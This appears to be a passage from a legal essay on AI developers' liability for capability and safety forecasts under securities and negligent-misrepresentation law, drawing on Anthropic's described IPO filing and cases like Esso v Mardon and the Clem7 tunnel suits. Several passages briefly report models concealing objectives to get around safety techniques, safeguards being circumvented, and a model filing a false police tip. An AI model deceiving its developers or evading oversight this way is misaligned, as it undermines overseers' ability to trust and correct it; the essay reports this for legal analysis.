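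*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) shows how much a forecaster can leave out. The drug company Sanofi predicted that US regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis treatment, but didn't disclose that the regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. They at first refused approval. The federal appeals court in New York still ruled for Sanofi, because its investors were sophisticated, knew that regulators and drug companies argue about trial design, and had no reason to expect Sanofi to report every exchange. An AI developer that didn't disclose its outside evaluators' objections to a forecast could make a similar argument, though investors know much less about what is normal in AI evaluation.

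### What warnings still protect

A company making its first offering can rely instead on "bespeaks caution", the judge-made doctrine that preceded the statutory safe harbor. The best-known case concerns the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In 1988 Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to finish building it, and said in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to pay all interest and principal. When the casino failed to earn enough, bondholders sued, partly under Section 11. The appeals court dismissed their case in 1993. The prospectus had warned of heavy debt, strong local competition and the absence of any operating history, and the judges held that no reasonable investor who read these warnings would have treated the forecast as a promise. They added that a general warning that the investment was risky would not have been enough.

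The doctrine protects only predictions. If Larkfield warns that a new prompting technique could push its model over the threshold, the warning may protect it when exactly that happens. The warning should not protect Larkfield against the complaint that nobody tested the model properly, because the quality of the testing was a present fact when the shares were sold. The doctrine also has no equivalent of the safe harbor's actual-knowledge requirement.

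Larkfield could also invoke Rule 175, which has no exception for first offerings. But the rule requires a reasonable basis for the forecast, so the question would again be whether the forecaster was careless. The rule also covers only listed types of business projections and plans, much like the statutory safe harbor.

### Risks that have already happened

The Ninth Circuit has twice allowed fraud suits over warnings that described a past event as a future possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court in *In re Alphabet* (2021) held that this could mislead investors, who would have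 assumed that no such failure had come to light. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that its business could suffer if outsiders misused users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court rejected Facebook's argument that the harm was still hypothetical because its business had not yet suffered, and let the investors' claims proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

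A model that evades its safeguards in a test may do its developer no harm, but under the *Facebook* ruling a later warning that safeguards "could" fail might still mislead investors. Both cases were about fraud, so the investors had to show scienter. A buyer could make the same complaint under Section 11 without showing it.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic submitted its draft to the SEC confidentially in June 2026. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on October 26. The company amended it on November 2, 10 and 17, and the SEC declared it effective on November 18. Section 11 tests the text as of that date, so Anthropic could correct a mistake in any earlier version without owing buyers anything under that section.

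Anthropic's list of risks was unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 when Meta first sold shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages for risks, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. Length alone gives no legal protection, and a short warning about the right danger protects a company better in court than a long list that omits it. OpenAI has not yet had to publish such a list because its offering was postponed until 2027. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on the offering in September.

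ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that Anthropic added that its ability to measure its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, "may decline as a result". It also warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

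The alignment warning probably gives Anthropic the most protection. A buyer who later challenges one of its safety forecasts under *Omnicare* would have to argue that the company hid a weakness in its evidence, but Anthropic had told buyers that the evidence might get worse. The warning about catastrophe includes only the fact that people have raised concerns, not a forecast of how likely management thinks the catastrophe is.

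Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and considerably downplayed the danger. Before the filing, The State of AI, a news site, had argued that underplaying the risk might expose Anthropic to more liability than stating it, because one of the company's alignment leads had publicly taken a darker view. A buyer could argue that a chief executive who reportedly puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% should not tell investors merely that others are concerned. But the press had reported the estimate before the shares went on sale, and courts tend to assume that investors know what newspapers have widely reported. A buyer who knew the truth cannot recover under Section 11.

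Candor about risk can hurt a company in lawsuits outside securities law. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and the four nonprofits that sued in November already quote the filing.

Anthropic also seems to have written with the hypothetical-risk cases in mind. It stated that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions and found that another warning had changed. In October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own AI development until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. If the October wording had still been in place on November 18, buyers could have brought a complaint like the one in *Alphabet* without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive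 them.

A few sentences still described risks as hypothetical. Anthropic wrote that autonomous systems could take harmful actions independently and at scale. In July, according to Philadelphia police, one of its models had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. A complaint based on that episode would be weak, because a single false tip is hardly harm at scale and ABC News had reported it before the sale.

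### A forecast that Anthropic treated as a finding

Rijo reports that in the November 2 amendment, Anthropic predicted that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safety measures Anthropic will take as its models improve, and this threshold is reached when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities advance. Three days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic then announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. Its reason, quoted by Zinner, was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

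Anthropic relied on a capability forecast to declare that it had already reached a milestone, and buyers could lose money if progress is slower or faster than forecast. Mowshowitz reads AI-driven research as the core of the company's business plan, so some people may have bought shares because they expected AI to speed up research. Others could lose money if the speedup comes sooner than expected and forces the company to delay products.

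A suit over this forecast would depend on the omission ground. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its timing, and that its redactions stopped METR from publishing forecasts of future models' performance. But a forecast can be thinly explained without being misleading, and Anthropic disclosed that it was relying on expectations, not on observations of its current models. Buyers would need evidence that Anthropic left out something that undercut the forecast, such as a contrary internal forecast or the fact that nobody had made a serious forecast.

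Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, illustrates what such a gap might look like. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The statement was true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. If a prospectus included a sentence like that, investors could argue that leaving out the number changed its meaning. Anthropic would answer that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

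### The damages sum

Section 11 has its own formula for damages. A buyer who still holds the shares recovers the price paid, up to the offering price, minus their value on the day of the suit. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic's shares are worth $60 when investors sue over a misleading forecast. The loss is $23 a share, and

1.127 billion × ($83 − $60) ≈ $25.9 billion.

That is the maximum before defenses, and it assumes that every share belongs to someone entitled to sue. Buyers who sold at $90 before the suit lost nothing, so they have no claim for damages. Someone who paid $100 on the stock market can claim only $23, because the formula excludes anything paid above $83. The company can also reduce damages by proving that part of the fall in price had other causes. If Anthropic showed that $15 of the $23 came from a general slump in technology shares, damages would fall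 to about $9 billion. The company has the burden of proof on this point, whereas in a fraud suit investors have to prove that the deception caused their loss.

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the offering, so it could probably pay even the larger sum. But it could not pay if the misleading forecast concerned a catastrophe that bankrupted the company. Investors might then recover nothing, because bankruptcy law puts shareholders' damages claims behind those of ordinary creditors.

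### Which shares count

Only people who bought shares issued under the defective registration statement can sue under Section 11. Slack went public in 2019 by letting existing holders sell directly on the stock exchange. About 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones became available at once. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares, the price fell, and he sued over the registration statement. He could not prove whether his shares were registered. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a buyer must trace the shares to the registration statement at issue.

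An investor may be unable to sue even if his shares very probably came from the offering. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected an investor's claim even though 99.85% of the shares on the market when he bought had come from the offering.

Anthropic's buyers start in a better position than Pirani because the company sold new registered shares in a conventional offering, and people who bought directly from the underwriters can easily trace theirs. Tracing becomes harder when other shares reach the market. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives an expected total of about 13.1 billion shares of all classes after the offering. Anthropic then enlarged the offering by 302 million shares, so only about one share in twelve is registered. The company also sold 313 million unregistered Class N shares to Google,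 Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally turn into ordinary Class A shares when their owners sell to outsiders. Once they mix with the registered shares, someone buying on the exchange may be unable to tell them apart.

Investors must also sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, the three-year limit expires in November 2029. The company told investors that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", and nobody will be able to judge that claim before then.

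### After the first sale

Anthropic now files regular reports with the SEC, so its new forecasts can qualify for the safe harbor. The law that applies to a sentence such as "we expect our next model to stay below the threshold" depends on when and where the company publishes it.

| Where the forecast appears | 1995 safe harbor? | What investors must prove about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
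| An essay while the company is private | No | Scienter |
| The registration statement for the first offering | No | Nothing |
| A press release by a reporting company | Yes | Actual knowledge, if the warnings fall short |
| The registration statement for a later offering | Yes | Actual knowledge, if the warnings fall short |

A developer therefore has the strongest legal reason to check its forecasts in the few weeks before its initial public offering. Afterward, an honest error in a prediction carries less legal risk, although the developer is still liable, even without fault, for misstatements of present fact in a later registration statement. It also has to keep the risk factors in its quarterly and annual reports current. Alphabet and Facebook were both sued by shareholders over risk factors in these reports.

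On November 30, Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a present fact, but any plan for when releases will resume is a forward-looking statement about products and could qualify for the safe harbor. Investors might reply that the essay appeared only 12 days after the offering began, while dealers still had to give buyers a prospectus, and that the statement was therefore made "in connection with" the offering, which would exclude it from the safe harbor. Congress did not define how long that connection lasts.

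## Negligent misrepresentation: who may sue over a careless forecast

Securities law mainly helps people who buy and sell shares. A bank that connects Larkfield's model to its payment system because of a careless forecast, and then loses money, will usually sue for negligent misrepresentation. It doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, but it must show a duty of care, carelessness, justified reliance and a loss. Many of these claims fail on the duty of care, because judges worry about letting everyone who hears a careless statement sue over it.

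### Why judges treat careless words differently

In February 1924, an accounting firm certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million. Stern's managers had falsified the books, and the company was insolvent. A finance company called Ultramares asked for a certified balance sheet and relied on it to make a series of loans, including three in December that totaled $165,000. Stern went bankrupt on January 2, 1925. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), the accountants had supplied 32 numbered copies of the certificate. They knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders and trading partners, but nobody had told them about Ultramares or how much money was at stake.

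A jury found the accountants negligent, but Judge Cardozo and his colleagues threw out that verdict, though they let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim. Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", a passage Chief Justice Lucas quoted in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992).

A careless driver can hit only the people near the car, but anyone can copy a statement and use it in any number of deals. People who rely on statements can also protect themselves in ways a pedestrian can't, such as checking the facts or demanding security for a loan. Cardozo contrasted the accountants with a public weigher who certified the wrong weight for a load of beans. The weigher had to pay because he issued the certificate for one buyer and one sale, so he knew who would rely on it and roughly how much an error could cost.

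### An oil company's forecast

In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for advice owes a duty of care in giving it, even if the advice is free and there is no contract. An advertising agency had asked, through its own bank, whether a client was creditworthy. The client's bank gave a favorable reference, the client failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The client's bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

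Twelve years later, English judges applied this principle to a forecast. In 1961 the oil company Esso planned a petrol station on a busy street in Southport and estimated that it would sell 200,000 gallons a year. The local planning authority then made Esso build the station back to front, with the pumps hidden from the main road, but Esso did not revise its estimate.

In 1963 Esso's local manager, who had 40 years' experience in the trade, gave the figure to a prospective tenant, Philip Mardon. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 gallons more realistic, but he deferred to the manager's expertise and signed a three-year lease. He sold 78,000 gallons in the first 15 months and only 86,502 in the third year, 43% of the forecast. By the time he gave up in 1967, he had lost his capital and run up a large overdraft.

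In *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976), Esso argued that a forecast is only an opinion. It relied on a 1927 case in which a New Zealand farmer was not liable for saying that his land could carry 2,000 sheep. Lord Denning replied in the Court of Appeal that nobody had ever farmed sheep on that land, so the buyer could judge its capacity as well as the seller. Esso, however, knew the local traffic and the sales of comparable stations, and it gave Mardon its forecast to persuade him to sign.

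The judges held Esso liable on two grounds. Esso had broken an implied contractual promise that it had made the forecast with reasonable care and skill, and it had broken a separate duty of care under *Hedley Byrne*. It had not guaranteed sales of 200,000 gallons. Lord Justice Ormrod explained that Esso would have owed nothing if sales had fallen short because a rival opened across the street or an unforeseen traffic scheme diverted drivers. Esso was liable because its forecast was one "such as no person of skill or experience should have made".

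Esso's original estimate was reasonable in 1961, but Esso was wrong to repeat it after the pumps were moved. Larkfield would make a similar mistake if its testers discovered a new prompting technique in March and its sales staff repeated January's capability forecast in April.

### The intended listener

Mardon met the forecaster in person, but the investor in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) had no such contact with the auditors it sued. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over, relying partly on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. It alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even though a takeover was foreseeable, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

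After *Caparo*, an adviser generally owes a duty only if it knows that its statement will reach the plaintiff, or an identifiable group that includes the plaintiff, for use in a particular kind of transaction, and that the plaintiff is likely to rely on it. If Larkfield publishes a safety case to inform a debate in Parliament and a hospital uses it to choose a supplier, the hospital has relied on it for the wrong purpose.

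Many American courts apply a similar rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers people who, in the course of business, carelessly supply false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". They are liable only to the person or limited group they intend to guide, or know that their client intends to guide. The rule also limits their liability to losses in the intended transaction or one much like it. For example, an auditor who knows that a client will use the audit to borrow $50,000 can be liable to the lender, even without knowing the lender's name. But an auditor who prepares a routine annual audit, with no particular transaction in mind, is not liable to a bank that later relies on it.

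California adopted this rule in *Bily*. Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer, planned to sell shares to the public in 1983. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts showing a $69,000 profit for 1982 and delivered 100 printed copies of its opinion. An expert for the investors who sued calculated that Osborne had lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt that September, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

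Lucas and the majority reversed the award. They held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, while the people the auditor intended to guide can sue for negligent misrepresentation. Lucas reasoned that an auditor depends on information from its client, and that wider liability could expose it to damages far out of proportion to its fault. He also noted that investors can commission their own audit or negotiate better terms. He doubted that wider liability would make audits much more accurate, since firms might refuse to audit young industries.

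New York is stricter. The accountant must know that a particular party will rely on the report for a particular purpose, and must also have had some direct link with that party, such as meeting the lender. A few states were more permissive and let any reasonably foreseeable user sue, but Lucas found that this approach had attracted little support.

### Can a prediction be false information?

Even someone the forecast was meant for may lose in the United States, because some courts hold that a prediction cannot be a misrepresentation. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a California appeals court rejected a driver's claim that her insurer had carelessly promised to pay for repairs. The court held that negligent misrepresentation ordinarily requires a false statement about the past or present. A legal handbook, *§ 6.1.3 Negligent Misrepresentation*, gives a similar rule for false promises of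 future conduct. But in *Kimmell v. Schaefer* (1996), New York's highest court upheld a judgment against an energy company's chairman who had encouraged investors to rely on its projections.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the problem by suing over the present facts that a forecast implies, much as investors can under *Omnicare*. In the Esso case, Lord Justice Shaw quoted an 1884 ruling that someone who knows the facts best and gives an opinion "impliedly states that he knows facts which justify his opinion". Plaintiffs can make the same argument in California, where Lucas wrote that a court may treat an opinion as a statement of fact if the speaker claims superior knowledge and the listener can reasonably rely on it. A customer suing Larkfield there should therefore allege that the company implied it had tested the model properly, rather than rest the case on the prediction's failure.

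### Four people who rely on a forecast

| Listener | Duty of care | Justified reliance | Recoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business customer told what a model will do | Yes | Usually, unless it knew better or agreed not to rely on the claim | Yes |
| A government that receives a safety case | Probably, if the developer submitted it for a specific decision | Possible, but harder if the government tests models itself | Often none, unless it bought the model |
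| An investor who reads an outside evaluator's report | Only if the evaluator meant to guide that investment | Harder if the report discloses large gaps | Yes |
| A member of the public who reads an executive's essay | Almost never | Rarely | Possible, but hard to trace to the essay |

**The business customer** has the strongest claim. Suppose Larkfield tells a bank that its model will resolve 90% of payment disputes without human help within a year. Larkfield's testers have since found that the model often misreads scanned documents, but nobody has revised the figure. The bank signs a contract, and the model resolves 35%.

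Larkfield knew who would rely on the forecast and why, so the duty is clear. Larkfield might argue that everybody knows AI is unpredictable. Vandercruyssen and Savill (2026), in *AI-related litigation set to get messier*, doubt that English courts would accept this as a complete answer, because generic caveats may carry little weight against a specific performance claim. They expect disputes about whether the supplier tested its system on real data and under real operating conditions or relied only on benchmark scores. The bank's claim would be weaker if it had run its own trial and seen the model fail.

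The bank can recover what it lost by signing, but usually not the profits it hoped to make. If it spent $20 million on installation, lost $5 million on wrongly settled disputes and saved $3 million in wages, it can claim about $22 million. It cannot add the $60 million it would have saved if the forecast had been right. Mardon's damages followed the same principle. Some American courts would dismiss the negligence claim and leave the bank to sue for breach of contract.

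**The government** may know exactly why it received a safety case, which would help it prove that it was owed a duty. The relationship was similar in *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), where California's insurance commissioner sued an auditor. The auditor argued that it owed no duty to those whose interests he represented, but the trial judge refused to end the case on that ground.

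Section 552 also has a broader rule for people under a public duty to provide information. They can be liable to anyone in the class that the duty protects, for losses in the transactions it covers. The Restatement suggests that this rule could apply to private companies that must file information for the public's benefit. A statute that requires developers to report risks might therefore widen the group that can sue, if its purpose is to protect people in their financial dealings.

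A greater difficulty for regulators is showing a loss they can recover. A regulator that lets Larkfield release a model because of a careless safety case has usually not lost money in a business transaction. American courts also generally don't let governments recover the cost of police, firefighters and other emergency services from whoever caused a disaster. An agency that bought the model for its own use is in a better position because it can sue as a customer.

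**The reader of an essay** has the weakest case. Suppose a retailer reads Amodei's warning about a botnet, closes its online shop in March 2027 and loses $200,000 in sales, but no botnet appears. Amodei wrote for the general public, the indeterminate class Cardozo had in mind. In *Gutter v. Dow Jones* (1986), Ohio's highest court rejected a comparable claim by an investor who had relied on an error about bonds in the *Wall Street Journal*.

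The retailer would also struggle to justify its reliance, because the essay gave no probability and was about what AI companies should do. In the United States, the First Amendment would be another obstacle. The result could change if a salesperson sent the essay to a particular customer as a reason to buy security software, because the company would then be using the forecast to influence a known buyer in a specific sale.

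### Agreements not to rely

Developers can use contracts to limit these claims. Some clauses cap or exclude damages. In a non-reliance clause, the customer states that it has not relied on anything said outside the contract. If the bank signed one, Larkfield would argue that the bank could not now claim that it relied on the sales forecast.

English courts can refuse to enforce either kind of clause if it is unreasonable. In *First Tower Trustees v. CDS* (2018), a landlord had told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems, although it had learned of asbestos in the building. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord could not rely on a non-reliance clause in the lease. A contracting party in England can also sue under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 instead of *Hedley Byrne*. Under the Act, which was passed too late for Mardon to use, the party that made a false statement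 must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

American states differ on whether a contract can block a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Delaware judges generally enforce a sophisticated business's clear promise that it did not rely on statements outside the contract. California judges are less willing to let a company exclude its own liability. In *Blankenheim v. E. F. Hutton* (1990), an appeals court there held that a contract could not excuse negligent misrepresentation, because state law treats it as a form of deceit. The outcome of a customer's suit may therefore depend on which state's law the contract adopts.

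### Outside evaluators

An investor who relies on an outside evaluator is in much the same position as the investors in *Bily*. The best-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, are small organizations. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models deceive their developers or evade their control. Both organizations gained more access to the leading companies in late 2026, which also made them more likely to be blamed for a careless forecast.

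Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive employee-like access and publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it.

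OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than promised.

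These arrangements probably create no duty to ordinary investors. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed shortly before the company sold its shares. METR could easily have foreseen that buyers would read it, but foreseeability alone does not create a duty under section 552. Anthropic said the program's purpose was public accountability. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promised insights to the company and the public, a group of unlimited size. In a 1998 Massachusetts case cited in *B. Economic Harm*, the auditor KPMG owed no duty even to an investor that had relied on its report in a large share purchase.

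An evaluator would be more exposed to liability if it helped with a specific deal. Suppose Larkfield wants to borrow $2 billion and asks an evaluator to estimate, for the lenders, when its next model will cross the dangerous-capability threshold. The evaluator knows about the loan and its amount, so it could owe the lenders a duty under section 552. Under New York's rule, the lenders would also need to show conduct linking the evaluator to them, such as a meeting to discuss the estimate. Working for free would not necessarily protect the evaluator, because the bank in *Hedley Byrne* was not paid for its reference.

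The lenders would still have to justify their reliance, and evaluators often say openly what they could not examine or disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the limits of its OpenAI work publicly. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had already argued that testing only a finished model is not enough for a meaningful safety assessment. A lender who ignored such statements could hardly claim that the report had seemed conclusive. But disclosing a gap does not excuse an evaluator's careless calculation from evidence it did see.

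Evaluators can also reduce their risk by revising their assessments when the facts change, which Esso failed to do. After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it updated its review to reflect expected changes to the report. It promised another update if changes in the final version materially affected its opinions.

The developer could be a more likely plaintiff. If an evaluator carelessly forecast that Larkfield's model would cross the threshold, and Larkfield delayed a profitable release for six months, Larkfield could argue that the evaluator owed it the care that an auditor owes a client. An evaluator with a modest budget would therefore want a contract that excludes or caps such claims, although the contract would not usually bind outsiders.

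Outsiders who suffer physical injury have broader rights than investors. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. She had no contract with the publisher, but it had presented itself as an expert and encouraged shoppers to trust the seal. An evaluator that let a developer advertise its model as "certified safe" would take a similar risk, though a detailed report full of reservations is much less like a seal. An Australian court has also held a credit-rating agency liable for the purely financial losses of investors it never dealt with, because the agency knew that sellers of the rated product would use its rating to attract them.

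## Traffic models and credit ratings: how courts judge a forecasting method

Once a court has found a duty of care, it has to decide whether the forecast was careless. Esso's mistake was easy to see because its staff repeated a sales figure after the pumps were moved. Many modern forecasts come from computer models with dozens of inputs, and a careless step inside one is harder to find. Some of the closest examinations of such models took place in Australian lawsuits over toll roads that attracted too few drivers and over a financial product that received the highest possible credit rating and then lost more than 90% of its value.

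### Reasonable skill, not a correct result

In 1973 the city of Mounds View, Minnesota, hired the architect Kenneth Walijarvi to design an addition to its city hall. When the city began to worry about damp, he wrote that his firm guaranteed that, in its opinion, the basement would stay watertight. Water later seeped in. The city argued that an architect automatically promises a building fit for its purpose. In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), the Supreme Court of Minnesota disagreed. It reasoned that architects, doctors, engineers and lawyers must all allow for "random factors which are incapable of precise measurement", so a client can expect the skill and judgment of a reasonable professional, but not a perfect result. Walijarvi's letter did not change this, because the contract allowed amendments only in a document signed by both sides. The city could still try to prove that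 he had designed the basement carelessly.

The judges also contrasted manufacturers, who can test a product before they sell it, with architects, who normally have only one chance to get a design right. A forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet resembles the architect's work. A claim that a finished model is safe is closer to the manufacturer's position, because the developer could have tested the model first.

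Clients who sue usually need an expert witness to explain what a competent professional would have done, although some mistakes are obvious without one. An earlier Minnesota case, *City of Eveleth v. Ruble*, established this requirement. Such experts are easy to find in architecture but hard to find in AI forecasting, which has no license and little settled practice. If a court decided that AI forecasting is not a profession, it would ask what a reasonable person with the developer's knowledge would have done, and it would probably examine the same evidence.

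A professional can take on a stricter obligation. In *Greaves & Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham, Meikle & Partners*, an English case reported in Estates Gazette, a builder hired structural engineers to design a warehouse and told them that loaded forklift trucks would cross its upper floor. The floor cracked within months, and repairs were expected to cost up to £100,000. Lord Denning held that the engineers, in their dealings with the builder, had implicitly promised a floor that could carry the trucks, so they were liable whether or not they had been careless. He reached this conclusion while repeating that a surgeon does not promise a cure and a solicitor does not promise to win. The other two judges stressed that the result depended on the facts of the case. Larkfield would run a similar risk if a customer explained that its business depended on the next model staying below the dangerous-capability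 threshold and Larkfield agreed to supply such a model.

### Three tunnels without enough traffic

Private companies built three Australian road tunnels with money from investors and lenders, whom they expected to repay from tolls. All three businesses failed when traffic fell far short of the forecasts.

| Tunnel | Forecaster | Vehicles forecast per day | Actual vehicles per day |
|---|---|---|---|
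| Lane Cove, Sydney (2007) | Parsons Brinckerhoff | 187,700 by 2011 | Just over 70,000 in 2012 |
| Clem7, Brisbane (2010) | AECOM | About 100,000 after 18 months | 24,000 in the first six months of tolls |
| Airport Link, Brisbane (2012) | Arup | Three to four times the actual traffic | A quarter to a third of the forecast |

BPC Law, the source of the Lane Cove figures, also reports that a second consultancy, Booz, predicted 149,900 vehicles a day even in its "downside case". That was more than twice the actual traffic. The financial company AMP sued both consultancies to recover the $80 million it had invested, plus interest. In its defense, Parsons Brinckerhoff emphasized that AMP itself advised funds on whether to invest. The engineering magazine ENR reports that Parsons Brinckerhoff later settled.

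Clem7's owners, a bank that had lent them money, and 696 investors sued AECOM. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) gives the forecast in the tunnel's public share offer document. In 2015 AECOM agreed to pay A$280 million to settle one set of claims (Bacon, *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, 2016). The investors' suit ended a year later with a payment of A$121 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). About A$19 million of that went on legal costs.

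Clem7's owners made detailed allegations about the forecasting model, which the Federal Court of Australia's *Rivercity Motorway Finance Pty Ltd v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd* (2012) lists. They said that AECOM had:

- assumed that drivers would pay to use the tunnel even when a free route was quicker;
- modeled only two peak hours on weekdays, and left out the other 22 hours, weekends and school holidays;
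- scaled up from the peak to the whole day with a multiplier taken from roads without tolls;
- never checked its forecast against traffic on comparable toll roads.

The multiplier alone can change a forecast considerably. If a model predicts 7,000 vehicles in the busiest hour, a multiplier of 13 gives 91,000 vehicles a day, while a multiplier of 10 gives 70,000. According to the owners, toll roads have lower multipliers than free roads, presumably because many drivers pay only when the free roads are jammed.

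The owners relied partly on a statute under which a prediction is misleading if the forecaster had no reasonable grounds for it. The forecaster has to produce evidence of those grounds. Unlike an American investor suing for fraud, the owners therefore did not have to prove scienter (an intent to deceive, or recklessness).

AECOM demanded that the plaintiffs say what assumptions would have been reasonable. Justice Nicholas refused to require this before their experts had reported. He thought an assumption may be unreasonable simply because there was "no sufficient basis to make it", so a plaintiff can often prove that it was unreasonable without proving what the right one was. He also ordered AECOM to hand over its traffic models in working form, with details of the software. If an AI developer had to do the same, the other side's experts could rerun its capability forecast with different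 inputs.

### Pressure from the bidders

AECOM's forecasters worked for a group of companies bidding to build Clem7, and a higher traffic forecast made the bid more attractive to investors. AECOM produced a "base case" and a more cautious "low case". Emails quoted by Bacon suggest an AECOM planner, Alan Broadbent, thought the low case more realistic and wanted investors to see both. A banker at ABN Amro, one of the bidders, replied that the low case would "only serve to confuse the investors", and the offer document contained only the base case.

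Another AECOM forecaster, Denis Johnston, wrote in July 2006 that a forecast might depend on 20 key assumptions, each with a plausible range. On Clem7 he had seen every one of them pushed to the end most favorable to revenue. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016) quotes his conclusion that the chance of them all turning out that way was "possible but low". Simple arithmetic supports him. Even if each assumption had a 90% chance of turning out at least that well, and all were independent, the chance that all 20 would do so is

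0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

In a real city the assumptions are connected, because a growing population also brings more jobs, so the chance that they all hold could be higher. But a forecast can still be implausible even if an expert could defend each of its assumptions.

AECOM denied believing that its forecast was unlikely to come true, and Johnston said the same in a statement. Nicholas said only that the email might have more than one meaning. An American dispute involved a clearer conflict of interest. Syncora, a finance company, had insured a toll-road deal arranged by the bank Macquarie. It complained that Macquarie had secretly promised the traffic forecaster "success fees". Macquarie acknowledged the fees but said that Syncora had never asked how it paid the forecaster. In 2013 a New York judge refused to dismiss the suit, and Macquarie later settled for $38 million, according to Infrastructure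 Investor's *Settlement shows cost of getting traffic forecasts wrong*.

### A trial that ended early

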